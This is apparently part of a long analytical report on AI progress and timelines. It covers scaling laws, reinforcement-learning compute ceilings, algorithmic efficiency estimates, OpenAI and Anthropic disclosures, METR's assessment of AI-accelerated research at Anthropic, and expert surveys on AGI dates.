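An 11 percent cut in loss from ten times the compute can come with a large improvement on hard problems, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens have little to do with difficult thinking. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1 percent to giving it 90 percent. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, which lowers the average by only 0.0045. If the average was 2, that is a drop of about 0.2 percent, even though the model can now solve problems that it almost always failed before.

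Small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. If any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a 50-step task about 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time.

Neither formula predicts which abilities will improve. The same fall in average loss could come from better arithmetic, better recall of football scores or slightly better guesses at punctuation. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with the loss on the kind of text the models had trained on. This supports the view that scaling improves many things at once, but a forecaster interested in one barrier needs to measure progress on it separately.

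The loss is a nearly useless measure of continual learning. Kaplan and colleagues measured it on short passages, using finished models whose parameters no longer changed. A model that could learn a profession over a year would hardly do better on that test than one that couldn't.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

Companies now follow this first stage, called pre-training, with reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours to test how the results of that second stage change with compute. In most runs, the team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematical problems and regularly checked its success rate on 1,000 similar problems kept out of the training set.

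The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the longest run, the team fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 chip-hours, and the fitted curve closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

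Different methods had different ceilings. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. The extra precision reduced a mismatch between the program that generates answers and the program that trains the model, which round numbers slightly differently. The ceiling also rose when the team let the model write longer answers, used more problems in each training step or changed the formula for learning from an answer. A change that kept chips from sitting idle mostly helped the model approach a similar ceiling with less compute.

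An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, and the original method has a ceiling of 52 percent and gets halfway there in 1,000 chip-hours. A more efficient method gets halfway in 250 hours, while another still needs 1,000 but has a ceiling of 61 percent. With B set to 1, the success rates are:

| Chip-hours | Original method | More efficient, same ceiling | Higher ceiling |
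|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41% | 48% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 51% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 52% | 52% | 61% |

After 2,000 hours, the more efficient method looks slightly better than the one with the higher ceiling. But the more efficient method can't get past 52 percent with any amount of compute, and the other passes that level after about 3,600 hours. Khatri and colleagues saw the same reversal in real runs, where smaller batches of problems, for example, did better at first and worse later.

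A company can therefore progress along a curve mostly by paying for chips, but finding a better curve depends on a discovery, even one as modest as noticing a rounding error.

Each ceiling applies only to a particular model and set of training problems. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so a company can sometimes raise a ceiling by spending more on the underlying model.

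A ceiling also depends on the whole combination of methods. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. Most of these runs approached about the same ceiling as the full combination and differed mainly in efficiency. Even undoing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the fix helped the larger one. All the tasks were in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked quickly, so the curves may look quite different for work that takes months to judge.

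### Ord's estimate of what a millionfold increase would cost

Reinforcement learning was a bargain at first because companies had spent so little on it. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from the later stages of training alone. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), asked what it would cost to continue. The estimate combines several rough relationships:

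1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before.
2. Earlier studies suggest that a model can match such a step by using about 1,000 times as much compute to think before it answers.
3. OpenAI's charts for a mathematics competition show that reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as longer thinking does. Thinking 100 times as long raised scores from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same gain from training would take 10,000 times the compute.
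4. A thousandfold increase in thinking is three factors of ten, so the same gain from reinforcement learning takes six, or a millionfold increase.

Ord applied this to Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips. An xAI chart suggested that reinforcement learning had used as much compute as pre-training, so any further increase in reinforcement learning would add directly to the total cost. A millionfold increase would take a million data centres of the same size and five years of the world's electricity production. Total compute would grow by closer to 500,000 times, since reinforcement learning was only half of it, but that makes no practical difference.

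Ord argues that reinforcement learning takes so much compute because it provides very little information. A model learns something from every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

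The estimate relies on a few charts from one company, mostly for one kind of mathematics problem, and on a rough conversion between thinking time and training. It also assumes the method stays the same. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would cut the electricity needed from five years' worth to about 18 days' worth, and a ten-thousandfold gain would cut it to about four hours' worth, roughly what a two-gigawatt data centre uses in a year.

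Nobody seems to have recalculated Ord's figure with newer methods, and companies keep the necessary data secret. But Ord expected only one or two more cheap jumps in reasoning, from scaling reinforcement learning by another 10 or 100 times. Within a year, AI models had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, and no company can have increased its training compute a millionfold. Either those jumps achieved far more than Ord expected, or companies found ways to get more improvement from the same compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) says that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data is a likelier explanation than ideas that help only at scale.

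In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Yarrow Bouchard cited Ord's figure as proof that near-term AGI through more compute is physically impossible. But the figure describes what it takes to scale up one method as it stood in 2025, and a better method can change that. It would be just as wrong to assume that companies are bound to find a better method in time because they have a strong reason to look for one.

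### Removing past improvements one at a time

An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

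Most of the improvements the team tested cut compute by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings gives a predicted 22-fold efficiency gain for the modern transformer over an LSTM, the kind of network researchers used for language before transformers. The measured gain was only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements the team couldn't test, such as better data, brings the total to a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

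The team found a probable explanation by comparing the two designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. This happens when two designs have different exponents. If an LSTM's exponent were 0.07 and a transformer's 0.093, halving the reducible error would take about 20,000 times as much compute for the LSTM and about 1,700 times as much for the transformer. Each halving would widen the compute gap by another factor of 12.

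Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch to transformers, 3.7-fold to the corrected balance of model size and data, and 2.6-fold to everything else they considered. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400-fold, still short of 22,000. The first two account for 88 percent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

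This changes how to interpret measurements of "algorithmic progress." *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which companies adopt the transformer in 2018 and invent nothing more, while their models keep growing. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, the usual method of measurement shows a further tenfold improvement in algorithms. Some of what looks like seven years of steady invention may therefore be the result of applying larger budgets to a single invention.

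The evidence for these numbers is thin. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that their conclusions extrapolate the curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the result. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than theirs.

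Data may matter more than these experiments suggest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han combined public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They caution that carefully selecting data may help small models more than large ones. They also argue that many design changes were valuable mainly because they let companies use more compute, rather than because they improved efficiency. Large training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory, and these changes made such runs possible.

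### Ideas that need compute to pay off

A University of Chicago team drew a similar distinction between compute-independent improvements, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. Josephson, a member of the team, presented it in a guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). The full paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), estimates from published results that the transformer made training 20 to 50 times as efficient, and that "mixture of experts", a design that uses only a few parts of a large network for each token, made it 7 to 11 times as efficient. Both count as compute-dependent, while typical compute-independent improvements gave less than a twofold gain.

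Sanderson and colleagues then tested several methods on models of two sizes. A value of 2 means that the method reached the same loss with half the compute, and a value below 1 means that it needed more:

| Method | Type | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token uses only some earlier tokens) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
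| Layer normalisation (steadies training) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |

The compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as the team expected, but even there performance was slightly worse with them than without them. The supposedly compute-independent methods helped less in the larger model. Comparing two models that differ in size by a factor of about two can't show what happens at a thousand times the scale, so the case for distinguishing the two kinds of methods depends mostly on published results for large models.

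DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, is the best-known example of ideas making up for a shortage of compute. US export rules kept the most advanced chips from the company. Training the model took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on more advanced chips and performed no better. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek-V3's training would cost about $5.6 million.

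The elevenfold difference is only a rough measure of better methods, because the two companies used different data and chips, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. The total also leaves out the cost of earlier research. Josephson adds that the most important methods behind DeepSeek-V3, including mixture of experts, work best at large scale. A group with only a few dozen chips could have copied the design and gained little. Sanderson and colleagues report that the head of DeepSeek said, "Money has never been the problem for us", and blamed the ban on advanced chips. The resource argument usually treats money and compute as one thing, but a government can prevent a company with plenty of money from buying advanced chips.

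### How far compute can replace an idea

Ideas that work only with enough compute strengthen the resource argument. A researcher with a small budget may try the right idea, see no benefit and drop it, while a rich company can test the same idea at a scale where it works. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. Some of the ideas needed for AGI could therefore already be published but not yet tested at a large enough scale. If so, more compute could turn them into working methods quite quickly.

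Tom Davidson, a researcher whose objection Josephson discusses, thinks large experiments are less necessary than this implies, because researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones. He notes that progress in algorithms hasn't slowed, even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. Small experiments can also mislead. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

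The same evidence limits the resource argument, since someone had to invent the transformer before compute could multiply its value. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that a company still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed more than 350 times as much compute to match a transformer. If its compute grew fourfold a year, it would have caught up with that transformer after a little over four years, but its rivals' lead would have grown by then. Money could have replaced the invention, late and at great expense, only because LSTMs kept improving with more compute instead of reaching a ceiling.

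Experiments could partly settle which of these describes continual learning. A company could take models of its present design at five or six scales, measure how much of a new job each retains after a month, and fit a curve to the results. If the curve rose steadily, the company could estimate what human-level learning would cost. A flat curve would be evidence against enlarging that design, but weaker evidence against a new one, because a design that does badly in small models may still work in a large one.

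## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies run large experiments that outside researchers can't afford, but they keep most of the results secret. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some figures on how their models had improved, and Anthropic let an outside team examine its internal data. These disclosures help to show how much of the improvement came from more training compute and how much came from better methods.

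### How fast methods improve

Anson Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better methods cut the training compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year. This required comparing models that had been tested on different benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between the two. Because many models had been tested on several of the same benchmarks, they could find the values that best fit all the scores, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. They then compared how much training compute models from different years had used to reach the same capability.

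If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result sixfold a year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute, which counts both gains, grows 24-fold a year, and better methods account for about 56 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If overcoming a barrier required 1,000 times today's effective compute, it would take 2.2 years at the combined rate, 3.9 years with better methods alone and 5 years with larger training runs alone.

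Estimates based on text-prediction error are lower. The 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain averages about 2.5-fold a year. A likely reason is that benchmarks also reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which text-prediction error does not capture.

Estimates of "catch-up" progress, or how quickly it becomes cheaper to match what the best models could already do, are higher than sixfold. For several levels of ability, the cost seems to fall 16- to 26-fold a year. But better methods probably explain only part of this. Companies tune newer models to well-known benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and newer models have often had extra training in reasoning. A company can also train a cheap model on the answers of a better one. Estimates from pre-training alone avoid most of these problems, but they leave out all improvements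 made after pre-training, so they are probably too low.

The catch-up rate is the wrong rate for estimating how soon a company will overcome a barrier that no model has overcome, because there is no better model to copy. Once one company solves continual learning, its rivals may match it cheaply within months, but we can't infer from their speed how long the first solution will take.

### OpenAI's error curve

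In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pre-training error of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wanted AI companies to agree on limits based partly on this measure, so that models don't become more capable than people can monitor. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came almost entirely from the later stages of training. Since GPT-5.3, the error has fallen quickly again.

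Pachocki links this fall to OpenAI's success in mathematics. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the models began to produce groundbreaking results once it moved to one with an error of about 0.76, compared with about 0.904 for GPT-4o, from 2024. If OpenAI calculates the error with natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from about 40 to 47 percent.

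The timing doesn't prove that lower pre-training error caused the mathematical results, because OpenAI was improving its reinforcement learning too. Zvi also lists reasons to doubt the curve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may affect the comparison. The company admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text, and Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

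### Why GPT-4.5 scored below o3

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own error curve but warned that pre-training error does not capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan compared the error with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), two news reports on the post, give the same figures for four OpenAI models:

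| Model | Pre-training error | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text, but it scored lower than o1 and o3. OpenAI had trained those two, but not GPT-4.5, to reason step by step. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same prediction error. GPT-4.5 scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o, although it reduced the error 14 times as much as o3 did.

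Larger pre-training runs still worked. GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o, which is a fairer comparison than o3 because neither GPT model had the reasoning training. GPT-4.5 might have beaten o3 if OpenAI had trained it to reason as well. The figures show that reinforcement learning was the better way to raise the score at that time, which fits Ord's point that it gave large gains for the money while companies had spent little on it.

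Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training error but scored 130, 133 and 140. These gains didn't require enormous training runs. The business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and cost a few tens of millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2025).

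That was still largely true in 2026. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less. Kaplan also said that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. This is a company's account of its own work, without an explanation of how Anthropic separated the effects of methods and compute.

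### Better methods also need compute

A timeline sceptic could take these disclosures as evidence against the resource argument. If most progress came from ideas, the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are spending on data centres may matter less than people think. The disclosures do count against the simplest version of that argument, in which a company buys a larger training run and gets a more capable model.

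But companies also use compute to find better methods. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training of released models. At $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, $5 billion would pay for fifty training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

Kaplan gives algorithmic progress most of the credit but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. AI models that help with the research need chips too. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had more than 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time.

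So a company can do a small training run and still use a lot of compute. The important question is how much slower the search for methods would have been with fewer chips, and outsiders can't rerun a company's history to find out. Companies also publish little about how they use their chips. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publicly report three things, including how they allocate compute.

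### Two answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research compute can replace researchers. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how strongly the companies shifted towards compute when it became cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

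In their baseline model, Whitfill and Wu count all research compute equally and estimate a σ of about 2.6. In their other model, they assume that the experiments that matter are close in size to the best current models, so they measure research compute by how many such experiments a company could run. If research compute grows a hundredfold and the best models also become a hundred times as expensive to train, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. This second model gives a σ of roughly zero.

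With equal weights on compute and labour, giving the same researchers ten times as much compute would raise research output 4.6-fold if σ is 2.6. If σ is zero, output wouldn't rise until the company also added more researchers or AI that could do their work.

The evidence on how large experiments must be to be useful is mixed. Khatri and colleagues could predict the results of a long training run from its first half, but some ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones. The truth probably lies between Whitfill and Wu's two models, and that range is too wide to settle disputes about timelines.

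There is also little data. OpenAI was founded in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and DeepSeek in 2023, so the four companies provide at most 27 company-years. All four were growing fast while compute was becoming cheaper and investors more enthusiastic, so it is hard to tell whether a company bought more chips because they were cheap, because they could replace researchers, or because it had just raised a lot of money.

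### What a slowdown in compute would do

If methods depend on research compute, progress should slow when compute grows more slowly, even if companies keep their researchers. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured progress by the "time horizon", the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take skilled people.

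Time horizons and compute both grew at fairly constant percentage rates between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, and derive that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. For example, if time horizons double every six months while compute quadruples each year, they would double every twelve months once compute only doubles each year.

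They then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute, in which growth slows. In one case, AI that can complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than it would if the past trend continued. This quantifies the conditional version of the resource argument and shows why it is risky to extend a trend that rapid spending helped to produce.

The model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without more compute. Newer data cast doubt on the steady trend the model relies on. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, and the growth of time horizons sped up by 40 percent that October. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. If better methods can speed up progress without a matching rise in compute,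 the delay could be much shorter than seven years.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's staff conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcounts and training compute. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

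The main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) is that Anthropic's AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends on which models it includes. Anthropic earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Other reasonable analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Alternatively, rivals may tune their models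 more closely to the benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with high uncertainty, that about 80 percent of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though some employees saw early signs that it soon might.

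METR also looked for bottlenecks to progress over the next twelve months. It saw no evidence of a significant limit in algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, or data, according to the finding quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR wasn't confident in that conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

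This is better evidence for the speed premise than the size of a budget, because METR looked at how the research was going. But others can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Commercial secrecy was another reason for the redactions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so a report of rapid progress could also have helped it attract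 investors. However, METR could draw its own conclusions, and Zvi notes that its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration.

### How much faster the researchers must have become

Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains in two steps why AI must have made researchers much more than twice as productive if it doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

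Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to speed up by more than the total. If methods improve sixfold a year and training compute grows fourfold, effective compute grows 24-fold. Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years of this growth into one, a 576-fold increase. If training compute still grows only fourfold, methods have to improve 144-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 2.8 times their old pace, in line with Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3.

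Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods. A two- to threefold speed-up therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra thinks it may now take about ten times as much, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

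Other forecasters have made similar calculations. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fourfold speed-up in labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering gives an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because researchers also do work other than engineering, and experiments still need compute.

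In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made their work up to twelve times as fast, which is close to Cotra's figure. But Infobae reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little thought and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the whole company's. For example, a programmer who finishes code twelve times as fast may still have to wait days for an experiment.

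### Whether AI caused the acceleration

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than AI assistance. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistance because coding agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic may have had the same jump later.

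METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview supports this. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as attributing the gains it could identify in the model to human research, without significant help from AI. But that account covers work done with older AI models, while METR's guess of 80 percent is about the acceleration in October 2026. Human discoveries could have started the faster progress, and AI could now be sustaining it.

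Karthik Tadepalli's reply to METR looks at research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can train models of the same size and still run many more experiments. Tadepalli models the speed of progress as

progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With this formula, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 to about 44 percent.

If progress doubled and one measures shares on a logarithmic scale, the 80 percent share means that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.74 (2^0.8) and everything else by a factor of 1.15. The 44 percent share means a factor of 1.36 from AI and 1.47 from everything else. According to the formula, AI must have multiplied research labour by about 2.7 in METR's version and by about 1.7 in Tadepalli's.

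The weakest part of Tadepalli's estimate is its assumption about the price of compute. Anyone who works out research compute from a company's spending has to divide by a price. For example, if research compute alone explains everything that AI doesn't, a share of 44 percent requires about 2.4 times as much of it as the old pace needed. Here is what happens if spending rises by that factor but the price changes:

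| Change in the price of compute | Increase in research compute | AI's share of a doubling in pace |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 30 percent | 3.4-fold | 21% |
| No change | 2.4-fold | 44% |
| Rises 30 percent | 1.8-fold | 61% |

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought compute prices might be rising, as they would if algorithms were improving quickly and chip supply couldn't keep up. If Anthropic was paying more for each chip-hour, its spending bought fewer experiments and AI's share would be larger. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its research chip-hours for each year.

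Money plays some role in all three explanations. If AI caused most of the acceleration, Anthropic's spending on chips paid for the AI's work. If research compute caused it, the spending led to progress more directly. The reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist credits also needs a lot of compute, although someone first had to make it work.

However, the explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI causes the acceleration, it can compound, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. Growth in research compute lasts only as long as companies can pay for it and chipmakers can supply it. One new method raises the pace once, and progress then continues at the new rate, as it seems to have done at OpenAI after 2024.

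### Well-specified tasks and missing ideas

METR's result applies to well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that a program or a language model can grade these tasks. METR warned that AI may not have improved as quickly at messier work. A doubled AECI growth rate is therefore compatible with no progress on learning a profession over a year, because the index doesn't measure that ability. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right, which makes further progress harder to measure.

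The same problem affects estimates of how much work AI does. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic found that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of 2026, and works with employees on about 90 percent. If the remaining work is mostly similar to what Claude already leads, AI may soon do most of it. But if it includes choosing which problems to work on or noticing that a whole approach is wrong, AI could take much longer to take over the last few percent than it took to reach 26 percent.

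These data can't show how often this kind of research produces a new idea, because an efficiency gain adds to the average whether it comes from one great insight or a hundred small adjustments to the training data. A company might improve sixfold a year for a decade through small adjustments without finding a way for models to learn continually. The right insight could also come next month, with little sign of it in the averages beforehand.

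OpenAI's results in mathematics show how suddenly an ability can appear, and Pachocki thinks a similar transformation is plausible in deep learning research. He expects further transformative abilities when the error falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the error curve. A forecaster who extends the curve can estimate when OpenAI will reach 0.70, but not whether a model with that error will be able to learn a new job.

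## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Data from AI companies show how fast models are improving but not when a missing ability will appear, so both sides of the timelines debate also appeal to expert opinion. Sceptics can cite a 2025 survey in which about three quarters of respondents doubted that scaling would lead to AGI.

### What researchers think of scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran a survey for a report on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, 67 percent from academics and 19 percent from corporate researchers. About a fifth of the respondents were students. When AAAI asked how likely it was that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, 76 percent chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models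 achieving AGI*.

The respondents were mostly academics, who may not know what companies have found in unpublished experiments, but company researchers have more reason to believe in their employers' methods. Such a large majority is real evidence that enlarging the models of early 2025 would not have been enough.

The survey is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because companies also pay for new approaches. OpenAI released its first reasoning model while AAAI was preparing the report, and a respondent could reasonably have counted the way it was trained as a new approach. Someone who thinks scaling won't be enough still has to estimate how soon researchers will find whatever else AGI needs.

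A smaller survey from October 2026 shows that some researchers expect both a breakthrough and an early date. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 54 of them thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and only 20 were sure that current methods would be enough. But 68 thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 54 and 68 add up to 122, at least 19 of the 103 respondents must have held both views.

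### The dates experts give

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger sample four times since 2016. For the latest survey, in December 2024, it emailed nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

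AI Impacts got very different forecasts depending on how it worded the question. The median forecast for when machines would be able to automate every occupation was 2098, compared with 2042 for every task. Only about 10 percent of those invited responded, and researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The AI must also cost no more than five times as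 much as a person doing the same work.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s, though this figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

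The institute also asked the experts what share of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description in 2030. The average answer was 23 percent. The blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports this as a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but an expert who was certain that only 23 of every 100 panelists would choose "rapid progress" would give the same answer.
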